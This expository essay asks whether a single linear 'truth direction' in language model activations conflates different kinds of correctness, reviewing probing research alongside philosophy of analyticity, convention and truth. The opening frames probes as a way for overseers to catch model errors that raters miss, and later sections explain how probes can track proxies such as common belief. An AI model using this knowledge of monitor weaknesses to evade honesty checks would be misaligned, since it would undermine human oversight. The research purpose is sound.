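# Does one truth direction in a language model conflate factual, definitional, mathematical and conventional correctness?

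## What is a truth direction, and how could it conflate kinds of correctness?

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal numbers along which true sentences separate from false ones. Researchers look for such directions because a model's output is a poor guide to the information it holds. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A reliable truth direction would help the people who oversee these systems check the output.

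Since 2022 several groups have reported finding a truth direction, often using short sentences about cities, chemical elements, Spanish words or numbers. These sentences are arguably not all correct for the same reason. "The city of Paris is in France" is correct because of how the world happens to be, and "37 + 15 = 52" is correct because of arithmetic. Other sentences are correct because of what their words mean, or because of a rule that people could have set differently. If one direction separates correct from incorrect sentences of all these kinds, it may be conflating several kinds of correctness. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers find the direction and partly on what counts as conflation.

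### From a sentence to a truth score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the list at every position from the list already there and the lists at earlier positions. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the", in which the numbers at "plays" can depend on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. Experimenters usually take the activation at the end of the sentence, often at the full stop, because it can depend on the whole sentence.

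A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers. If we picture an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, the weights form an arrow in that space, and the arrow's direction is the candidate truth direction.

There are two common recipes for choosing the weights. One is logistic regression. The researcher collects activations $h$ for sentences labelled true or false, subtracts their average $\mu$, and fits weights $w$ so that

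$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit one such probe at every layer and define $w$ as the truth direction of that layer.

The other recipe needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true sentences and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

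$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why logistic regression and difference of means can find different truth directions. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it separate the training sentences but moves the result away from the truth direction. In a difference of means, the unrelated feature cancels out if it is equally common among true and false sentences. The truth direction found in a model therefore depends on the method as well as the layer.

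With either recipe, the truth score of a new sentence is $w \cdot (h - \mu)$, with $\theta$ in place of $w$ for the second. Researchers often grade the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the sentences well but ranks false ones above true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the true sentences in a group score 5 and the false ones score 3, the AUROC is 1, even though a cut-off at zero would label them all true.

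A probe's high score on its training sentences is weak evidence that it has found a truth direction. When there are fewer labelled sentences than numbers in an activation, some weighted sum of those numbers will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. New sentences from the same template are a better test, but a probe can still pass by using a quirk of the template. Transfer, or how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another, is more informative.

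### The first truth directions

Burns and colleagues found their direction without any true/false labels. They took yes–no questions, wrote each one out twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" attached, and subtracted the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation so that the answer word itself would not give the game away. Then they looked for a linear probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two versions make this quantity small:

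$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. Truth doesn't appear in the formula, so the method relies on the assumption that few other features of a sentence behave this way. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. It also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

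Burns and colleagues gave "Is 22+59=237?" and "Are cats mammals?" as examples of questions the method should handle, so they assumed from the start that one notion of a right answer covers both arithmetic and animals. They did not test this assumption, since their ten datasets covered subjects such as film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense, but not arithmetic.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labelled data, using 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, they filled a template from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made the false version with a value from another row. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with average accuracy between 71% and 83% depending on the model. When they gave one of the models a few labelled examples and asked it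 to judge the sentences itself, its accuracy was about 54%. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not yield a direction, but its success on unseen topics suggested that some signal of truth was shared across topics.

Marks and Tegmark then looked for a direction in the strict sense in three models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family. They used only sentences that nobody would dispute, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Directions found on one dataset transferred better to the others in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" sentences was opposite to the one for "smaller than" sentences, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of sentence shared the same direction. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so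 the trend with size may matter more than the exact numbers.

They also added the direction to the model's activations on a false sentence and checked whether the model then labelled the sentence true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false sentence true as confidently as it does a true one. With a difference-of-means direction computed from sentences about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on false Spanish translations. With the logistic-regression direction from the same data, it scored 0.33, although the two probes classified those translations about equally well.

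Interventions matter because a probe shows only that information is present. The philosopher Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), sets out four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A high AUROC is evidence for the first condition, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions bear on the others. However, they also report building a direction from text unrelated to truth, labelled only by whether the last word was likely or unlikely. This direction classified truth badly but still scored 0.70 as an intervention in the 13-billion-parameter model. Changing a model's verdict by intervening on a direction is therefore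 weak evidence that the direction represents truth.

### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on negated sentences. Its accuracy was 81% to 83% on plain scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is below chance. Adding the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated sentences only to between 53% and 60%. The label-free method was 50% to 57% accurate, and its probes had mostly learned which sentence of each pair contained the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

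Results below chance are a clue, though, because a probe that had found nothing relevant would land near 50%. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are at work. They approximate the activation of a sentence as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

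The failure follows from the formula. In plain sentences truth shifts the activation along $t_G + t_P$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on plain sentences alone will point that way. In negated sentences truth shifts the activation along $t_G - t_P$. The gap that the probe sees between true and false negated sentences is then proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

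If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, the gap is negative and the probe scores false negated sentences higher than true ones. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero.

Training on both sorts of sentence makes it possible to isolate $t_G$. A classifier built on it reached 94% on unseen topics, but so did ordinary logistic regression with the same balanced training data, which suggests that the data mostly explains that result. The $t_G$ classifier did better on role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, with 95% against 79% for logistic regression. (Later conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8%.) Bürger and colleagues also noticed that different types of statement need different cut-offs, so it matters in practice that AUROC doesn't depend on choosing one.

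Poulis and colleagues have since revised this picture by examining every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction dominates. If those shares are a rough guide to the squared lengths in the formula, probes in early layers should rank true and false negated sentences in the wrong order, and later probes should not. The results fit this prediction. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-dimensional arrangement as a temporary stage in the computation.

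A factual sentence is still factual when negated, but the negation result shows that a probe can easily pick up a feature that agrees with truth in one group of sentences and opposes it in another. The same could happen between factual and arithmetic statements. There may also be narrower truth directions beside the general one. When Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, true and false sentences about cities could still be told apart, presumably by features that track truth only within that topic.

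### True statements and right answers

Papers about "the truth direction" measure different things. Marks and Tegmark study statement truth, which is whether a sentence the model reads is true. They deliberately exclude question answering because, they argue, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Burns and colleagues study answer correctness, using a probe that scores an answer attached to a question. Liu, Chen and colleagues also study answer correctness in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, where they look for a boundary between a model's own correct and incorrect outputs. Azaria and Mitchell apply one classifier both to sentences the model reads and to sentences it writes.

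A response can be correct for the task without being a true statement. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and replies "Paris is in Egypt", it has followed the instruction but produced a false statement. In mathematics, judging a statement and giving an answer are also different tasks. To recognize that "37 + 15 = 52" is true, a model has to check a finished equation, but to answer "What is 37 + 15?" it has to produce the number. A direction that separates its right answers from its wrong ones might track how strongly the model favored an answer, which is closer to confidence than to truth. A shared direction for answers would therefore not establish a shared direction for statements, or vice versa.

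### What "conflate" could mean

The claim that one direction conflates the kinds of correctness could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

1. **Conflation by sharing.** One direction separates true from false for every kind of statement.
2. **Conflation by loss.** The model's activations keep no record of which kind of statement it is dealing with.
3. **Conflation by proxy.** The direction tracks something other than truth, such as accepted opinion, that usually coincides with it.

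Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose that its statements sit at these points:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Mathematical | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the factual statements gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). One trained on the mathematical statements gives (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), the same direction, so each probe transfers perfectly to the other kind. This is conflation by sharing but not by loss, because the second number is 0 for every factual statement and 1 for every mathematical one, and a second probe along that axis would recover the kind without error. A true fact and a true sum get the same truth score, so someone who keeps only that score loses the kind, although the information is still in the model.

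If the mathematical statements move to (0, 1) for true and (0, −1) for false, while the factual ones stay where they were, the two kinds have truth directions at right angles to each other. The factual probe gives both mathematical points a score of 0, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Yet a probe trained on both kinds together would point along (1, 1), where every truth scores 1 and every falsehood −1. Training on either kind alone would not have found this direction. Good results from a probe trained on a mixture are therefore weaker evidence for a common code than good transfer from one kind to the other. Failed transfer, in turn, doesn't rule out a direction that works for both kinds.

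Conflation by proxy does not show up in the coordinates. If the true statements are also the widely accepted ones, changing the first axis's label from "true" to "widely accepted" leaves every number in the table the same. Levinstein and Herrmann list many such stand-ins, among them "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". They argue that careful data collection cannot remove them all, because researchers can label a sentence with confidence only when its truth is fairly settled. Dropping the labels does not help much either, because being believed by most people also tends to flip between a clear-cut sentence and its negation, so it can satisfy the consistency formula about as well as truth does. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their uncontroversial sentences.

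The stand-ins are probably harder to remove for some kinds of correctness than for others. Anyone can write down a long multiplication that nobody has ever held an opinion about and then compute the answer. It is much harder to separate correctness from general acceptance in the rules of chess, because acceptance is a large part of what makes a move legal.

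## How do factual, definitional, mathematical and conventional correctness differ?

Factual, definitional, mathematical and conventional correctness differ in what makes a statement correct, how someone could check it, and whether it could have been incorrect.

| Kind | Example | What makes it correct | How one finds out | Could it have been otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Paris is in France | How the world is | Observation, or the word of someone who observed | Usually yes |
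| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | What the words mean, with some help from logic | Understanding the words | No |
| Mathematical | 37 + 15 = 52 | Numbers and how they relate, on the most literal reading | Calculation or proof | No |
| Conventional | A bishop moves diagonally | A rule or practice that a community follows | Learning the rule | Yes, since the community could have had another rule |

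The last column is about what a sentence says, given the meanings its words actually have. Any true sentence could have been false if its words had meant something else. W. V. Quine (1951) points out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if "killed" had meant "begat". Likewise, if we wrote numbers in base eight, "37 + 15 = 52" would be false and "37 + 15 = 54" would be true. Since every sentence depends on convention for its meaning, this dependence can't distinguish conventional correctness from the other kinds.

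### Meaning, knowledge and necessity

Three pairs of terms recur in the philosophical literature on these kinds, and each pair answers a different question.

*Analytic* and *synthetic* concern meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* describes analytic sentences, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", as ones people seem to know "just by virtue of knowing just what the words mean". "Paris is in France" is synthetic. *A priori* and *empirical* concern knowledge. A belief is a priori if someone can justify it without evidence from the senses. *Necessary* and *contingent* concern whether things could have been otherwise.

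For a long time, philosophers often treated the three pairs as one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that the terms "analytic truth", "necessary truth" and "a priori truth" have at times been used interchangeably. Saul Kripke distinguished them in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that "Water is H₂O" is necessary, although chemists had to discover it. He also argued that someone could know a priori that the standard metre bar was one metre long, although the bar could have had another length.

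If Kripke is right, no single distinction, such as necessary versus contingent or a priori versus a posteriori, neatly separates the four kinds of correctness. Mathematical statements are necessary, and people can usually know them a priori, but it doesn't follow that they are analytic. If they are, mathematical correctness may be only an elaborate form of definitional correctness.

### The case for truth by convention

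Many empiricists of the early twentieth century held that knowledge of the world comes from the senses. This made logic and mathematics hard to explain, since nobody tests 7 + 5 = 12 by experiment. The traditional explanation was that people perceive mathematical truths through a special faculty of intuition, but nobody had described this faculty satisfactorily.

We can decide that "bachelor" is to mean "unmarried man", and this decision seems to make "All bachelors are unmarried men" true. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), and Rudolf Carnap, in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), thought that logic and mathematics work the same way on a larger scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Carnap held that people choose a linguistic framework whose rules settle which inferences are correct and whether there are numbers to talk about.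 They can ask which framework is more convenient, but there is no further question of which one is right.

This view would leave only one real contrast, between factual correctness and the other three kinds. Mathematical correctness would be a case of definitional correctness, which would come from convention.

### Quine's regress

Quine doubted this view from early on. Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, begins by arguing that definitions can preserve truth but can't create it. "Kilometre" abbreviates "a thousand metres", so "The altitude of Kibo exceeds six thousand metres" and "The altitude of Kibo exceeds six kilometres" must have the same truth value, but the definition doesn't make either sentence true. Both are in fact false, since modern surveys put Kibo, the summit of Kilimanjaro, at about 5,895 metres. Similarly, definitions could turn mathematics into abbreviated logic, but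 something else would have to make the logic true.

Perhaps we could simply stipulate that the truths of logic are true. There are infinitely many of them, so we would need general conventions, such as this one:

> **M.** If a sentence *x* is true, and the sentence "if *x* then *y*" is true, then *y* is to be true.

Suppose we have already accepted "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the street is wet". Does M make "The street is wet" true? Applying M to these sentences gives us:

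1. If those two sentences are true, then "The street is wet" is true.
2. Those two sentences are true.

Drawing the conclusion from (1) and (2) means going from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", which is the kind of step M is supposed to authorize. If we appeal to M again, we get a longer conditional with (1) and (2) in its "if" clause, and we need the same step to use it. Lewis Carroll described much the same regress in 1895. In Quine's version, it means that we need logic to derive logic from the conventions.

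Quine saw that the regress might be avoided if people adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words only later, as they speak a language long before anyone writes its grammar. He granted that this fits what people actually do, but objected that we can then no longer say what adopting a convention consists in, so calling logic conventional risks becoming "an idle label". Jared Warren replies in *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention* (2017) that the regress refutes only the view that logic rests on explicit conventions, and that implicit ones do have explanatory value. The regress is therefore a weaker objection than its reputation suggests, particularly since it is doubtful that Carnap ever held the explicit version.

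A less famous argument in the same paper is more relevant to the four kinds of correctness. Quine shows that stipulation works for empirical science too. We could declare a few general principles about "later than" true by convention, then do the same for "body", "mass", "energy" and so on. If mathematics counts as conventional merely because someone could set it up this way, then so does physics. Quine thinks the remaining difference is one of degree, with logic and mathematics among the statements people would give up last.

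### The circle of synonyms

In 1951, Quine attacked the idea of analyticity itself. He began with "No unmarried man is married", which is a truth of logic because it stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" can become false if we reinterpret its words, but replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns it into the first sentence. So we can explain why the second sentence is analytic if we can explain what makes two expressions synonyms.

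Dictionaries can't explain synonymy, because a lexicographer only reports synonyms that people already use. A more promising test counts two expressions as synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. In a simple language without the word "necessarily", this test is too easy to pass. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to exactly the same animals, so they would pass, yet they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" fixes the problem, because "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true but becomes false if we replace the second "heart" with "kidney". However, Quine thinks that we understand "necessarily", in the sense the test needs, only if we already understand "analytic", so he considers the argument close to circular.

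Quine allows one exception to his criticism of definitional correctness: a new symbol introduced purely as an abbreviation. The symbol is synonymous with the longer expression because its inventor made it so, but few ordinary words began that way.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to escape the circle by calling a sentence analytic if, given what it means in its language, it is true in every possible world. Quine answered that "possible world" belongs to the same circle. Rescorla (2011), in *Notes to Convention*, adds that most philosophers would now say Lewis's definition captures necessity at best, not analyticity. For example, "Water is H₂O" is true in every possible world if Kripke is right, but nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of "water".

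### What understanding can justify

In *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Boghossian (1996) argues that Quine was right to reject the metaphysical notion of analyticity but wrong to reject the epistemic one. A sentence is metaphysically analytic if its truth depends only on its meaning and not on the facts. It is epistemically analytic if understanding its meaning is enough to justify believing it.

Boghossian rejects the metaphysical notion because of a truism that holds for any sentence $S$:

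$$S \text{ is true} \iff \text{for some } p,\ S \text{ means that } p, \text{ and } p.$$

Our use of words settles what $S$ means, but not whether $p$. For example, before anyone gave the words in "Either snow is white or it isn't" a meaning, snow was already either white or not.

The epistemic notion is more defensible. Anyone who knows some elementary logic and knows that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" can tell without a survey that bachelors are unmarried. Boghossian argues that Quine's circle doesn't threaten this unless we deny that there are any facts about meaning. If there is a fact about what "cow" means, there is also a fact about whether the French "vache" means the same. So anyone who denies that there are facts about synonymy should also deny that there are facts about what individual words mean. Quine came to hold that view, but most philosophers have not.

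For basic logic, Boghossian appeals to implicit definition, on which "and" means whatever makes certain inferences valid, such as the step from "A and B" to "A". Twenty years later, in *Postscript*, Boghossian was less confident about how much understanding can justify. We know a priori that nothing is red and green all over, but someone could have the concept of red without the concept of green, so this knowledge can't be part of grasping either concept. Some experts also understand "Anyone who knows *p* believes *p*" perfectly well and think it is false. If understanding the sentence is enough to justify accepting it, it is hard to see why it doesn't correct these experts.

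The metaphysical notion still has defenders too. García-Carpintero (2012), in *Vindicating Analyticity*, thinks that Boghossian conceded too much to Quine.

The epistemic notion justifies including definitional correctness in the table, at least for clear cases like triangles and bachelors. But it separates definitional from factual statements by how people can come to know them. If Boghossian is right about the truism, "A triangle has three sides" is true in the same way as any other true sentence, because triangles do have three sides. "Correct because of what the words mean" is then shorthand for "anyone who understands the words can see that it is correct".

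### What makes arithmetic correct?

Understanding the words may not be enough to tell whether a mathematical statement is true. A person can know what "prime" means without knowing whether 8,051 is prime. Calculation shows that it isn't, since 83 × 97 = 8,051, but this leaves open what the calculation is about.

Paul Benacerraf's 1973 paper "Mathematical Truth" turned this question into a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* describes as a conflict between two constraints. The semantic constraint is that mathematical sentences should be true in the same way as other sentences. "Paris is large" is true if Paris exists and is large, so "17 is prime" should be true if 17 exists and is prime. The epistemological constraint is that an account of mathematical truth should fit a plausible account of how people know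 things. We know about Paris because light, sound and other people's reports reach us from there, but nothing reaches us from the number 17, because it has no location and no effects.

Platonists, who believe that numbers exist outside space and time, satisfy the semantic constraint but struggle with the epistemological one. Philosophers who identify truth with provability from axioms can explain how we know mathematics, because people can check proofs, but on their view "true" means something different in arithmetic than in geography. They also have to deal with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. On the usual view, each of those sentences is still either true or false.

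Balaguer's *A Platonist Epistemology* (1995) defends platonism against Benacerraf by arguing that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If so, every consistent theory correctly describes some objects, and mathematicians can know about numbers without any contact with them, as long as they know their theory is consistent. The drawback is that this view requires a very large number of mathematical objects, with rival geometries each true of its own objects.

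An example from Quine shows the difficulty of avoiding the problem by letting mathematical axioms define their terms. Suppose that "sphere" means whatever makes a certain set of geometrical axioms true. Those axioms come out true if "sphere" covers all spheres, but also if it covers only spheres a foot or more in diameter. Quine considers a definition on which a thing must fit every such reading to count as a sphere. The theorems of geometry all survive, but a baseball is too small to fit the second reading, so "A baseball is roughly a sphere" becomes false. Mathematical words also appear in factual sentences, and a definition that preserves the theorems can still make a true factual sentence false.

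### Conventions as solutions to a shared problem

Quine's worry about idle labels was one of the things that led Lewis to his own theory. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), set out to explain how people can have conventions that they never agreed on and perhaps cannot describe. He starts from coordination problems, in which what is best for each person depends on what the others do. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are an example:

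| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the payoffs to you and to the other driver. Left–left and right–right are both equilibria because neither driver can do better by switching alone. Their payoffs are equal, but past experience can lead drivers to choose one over the other. If everyone has seen other people keep right, everyone expects them to do it again, which gives each driver a reason to keep right too.

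In Lewis's first, rough definition, a convention is a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem that general conformity solves. Police fines have little effect on which side of the road people drive on, since a sensible driver would risk a fine to drive on the wrong side if all the other traffic were there. A behaviour with no workable alternative, such as eating or breathing, is not a convention.

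*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view, but disputes that conventions require a group. It argues that one person can have conventions too, as arbitrary habits that coordinate their past and future selves.

Chess fits Lewis's account less well than traffic does. Cars could move without a rule about which side to keep to, but nobody could castle or give checkmate without the rules of chess. The philosopher John Searle calls rules like the traffic rule regulative and rules like those of chess constitutive. Constitutive rules, he argues, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill because it counts as twenty dollars in the United States. This is an institutional fact, unlike the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which doesn't depend on any institution.

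Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this distinction is. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala think that "X counts as Y" rules reduce to instructions of the form "Do X". Searle replies in *Status functions and institutional facts* that instructions leave out the rights and duties that institutions create. *Constitutive Rules* (2018) notes that there is no consensus even on whether rules constitute games like chess.

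### A fact about a community, or a verdict under its rules

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country changed sides. Consider two things someone might say there today:

- "It is a convention in Sweden that cars keep right."
- "That car is on the correct side."

The first sentence describes how Swedes behave and what they expect of each other. We could check it by watching the traffic, and it was false in 1966. It is a factual statement by every test in the table, like "Paris is in France", even though people could have chosen differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers would deny that claims about property or the value of money are true or false, though both seem to depend largely on convention.

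The second sentence judges a particular car by the convention. If one driver strays to the left, that driver is on the wrong side, but the convention in Sweden is still to keep right. If everyone moved to the left and stayed there, the convention would change, and so would the side on which a car is judged to be wrong.

The claim also has a conditional version, "Under a rule that cars keep right, a car on the left is breaking the rule." This was as true in 1966 as it is now, because it follows from the content of the rule, whether or not anyone obeys it. It is closer to a definitional truth than to a factual claim about Swedes.

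The sentence "A bishop moves diagonally" can be a report of how people now play chess, a judgment about what a player may do, or part of a rule book. It may even be true by definition, if "chess" means the game with those rules. Lewis noticed a similar ambiguity in language. He says Welsh people use Welsh by convention, but "Welshmen use Welsh" might be true by the definition of "Welsh", in which case it would not state a convention. The history of chess doesn't settle which reading is right. The medieval forerunner of the bishop jumped exactly two squares diagonally. Medieval players were playing a different game if the modern rules define "chess", but chess by older rules if chess is a tradition that can survive rule changes.

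Some consequences of a conventional rule are mathematical, and nobody chose them. The chess community chose the rule that bishops move diagonally, and it follows that a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. Each diagonal step changes the bishop's row and column by one, so the sum of the two stays even or stays odd, and that determines the color of the square.

Many apparent cases of conflation disappear once we separate these readings. A truth direction that gives the same score to "Drivers in Sweden keep right" and "Paris is in France" has treated two factual statements alike. A better test would use a verdict, such as whether a player may move a bishop from d3 to h7 in a given position. Even this verdict may combine a fact (these players are following this rule) with a consequence of the rule. Whether anything is left over depends on whether Searle is right that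 institutions create rights and duties that a description of behaviour leaves out.

### Water, Pluto, the metre and 17

"Water is H₂O" counts as a factual statement because chemists needed evidence to establish it. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton still thought the formula was HO. But "how the world happens to be" describes the statement badly, because Kripke argued that it could not have been otherwise. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water. Philosophers still dispute where this necessity comes from. Alan Sidelle, who defended conventionalism about necessary truth in 1989, would trace it to how we use the word "water": we apply it to whatever has the same composition as the stuff in our lakes, and chemists find out what that composition is. Kripke's more realist followers think the necessity lies in the nature of water.

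Pluto's classification changed in 2006 although Pluto itself stayed the same. That August, the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. "Pluto is not a planet" therefore depends on a fact about a community (the vote), a definition, and a fact about Pluto's orbit. Observation also prompted the vote, since astronomers had recently found a distant body that seemed larger than Pluto.

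Quine in 1951 and Lewis in 1969 both put the number of planets at nine. If the 2006 vote changed the meaning of "planet", what they wrote was true in the language of their time, but if the astronomers worked out what planets had been all along, Quine and Lewis were mistaken. Quine's own account of how scientists define terms supports the first interpretation, because on that account a definition keeps a word's clear uses, sharpens its unclear ones, and stipulates a synonymy that did not hold before. But astronomers who think the new definition picks out a real natural grouping have some reason to prefer the second.

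A sentence can move from one kind of correctness to another without a change in its wording. Until 1983, "Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second" was a measured result, with an uncertainty of about one metre per second. That year, the international body responsible for units defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, which made the sentence true by definition. Measurements that would once have been used to correct the figure for the speed of light are now used to correct the length of measuring rods. Quine described this pattern in 1936, when he wrote that Einstein's definition of simultaneity had turned a surprising principle about light into a convention.

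A statement can also change from definitional to factual. Newtonian physicists defined kinetic energy as ½*mv*², and Einstein's mechanics later made that equation false. Quine took such cases to show that being conventional is a temporary status and not a lasting kind of truth. They show at least that we may need to know when a scientific sentence was written, as well as how it is worded, to tell whether it is definitional or factual.

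Kripke's example of the metre uses an earlier definition, based on a metal bar in Paris. Someone who used that bar to fix the length of a metre could know without measuring that the bar was one metre long, even though heat could have made it longer. Critics reply that this person knows only how to use the word "metre" and has learned nothing about the bar.

Nobody disputes that 17 is prime, which can be proved by checking that neither 2 nor 3 divides it, because any larger factor would be paired with a smaller one. What the word "prime" covers is partly a matter of convention. Some mathematicians counted 1 as a prime into the early twentieth century, and mathematicians today do not. They agreed about which numbers divide 1 and differed only over whether to call it prime. Philosophers also disagree about what makes "17 is prime" true. Platonists say it is the number itself, while Warren, who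 defends conventionalism about both arithmetic and logic, says it is the rules for using number words.

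## Is truth one property across these kinds, or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether truth is one property that statements come to have in different ways, several properties that share a name, or hardly a property at all. "Paris is in France" and "17 is prime" may be true in the same sense but for different reasons, just as people who are citizens by birth and people who are citizens by naturalisation hold the same citizenship.

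Nearly all of them accept this schema:

> "*p*" is true if and only if *p*.

Replacing *p* with a sentence gives an instance of the schema: "17 is prime" is true if and only if 17 is prime. The schema works equally well for sentences about cities, triangles, sums and bishops. The logician Alfred Tarski used it in the 1930s as a test that any definition of truth must pass. The dispute is about whether there is anything more to truth than this schema.

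### Correspondence, coherence and deflation

G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell held from about 1910 that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes a modern version in which facts are made of things, properties and relations, and a true proposition has the same parts in the same arrangement. "Paris is in France" corresponds to a fact made of Paris, France and the relation of being in. If "17 is prime" is true in the same way, there must be a fact with the number 17 as a part, which again raises Benacerraf's question of how anyone could know about it. "A triangle has three sides" would correspond to a fact about triangles, and "A bishop moves diagonally" to a fact about players or their rules. Correspondence theorists can therefore treat all four kinds of statement as true in the same way, but only if they accept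 many sorts of fact.

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence usually requires more than consistency. This suits mathematics, because a theorem's truth depends on the axioms and other theorems. It also suits definitional statements, which have to fit how we use other words, and conventional verdicts, since a ruling on a chess move is right if it fits the rest of the rules. The theory has more trouble with factual statements. Someone who believed that Paris was in Italy, and adjusted every other belief about Europe to match, might also have a coherent system. A coherence theorist can reply that there is no world apart from the right system of beliefs, but this is a form of idealism, and few philosophers today want to accept idealism to explain factual truth.

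Deflationists think the instances of the schema are all there is to say about truth. Paul Horwich's version, minimalism, applies the schema to propositions and treats its instances as basic, with no deeper theory to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates the idea with "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" and "The earth revolves around the sun". Venezuela's political history explains why the first is true and physics explains why the second is, but no single explanation covers both. On this view, the two sentences share the property of being true only in the thin sense in which chess and catch share the property of being games. Whales and bats share the property of being mammals in a stronger sense, because common descent explains why both are mammals.

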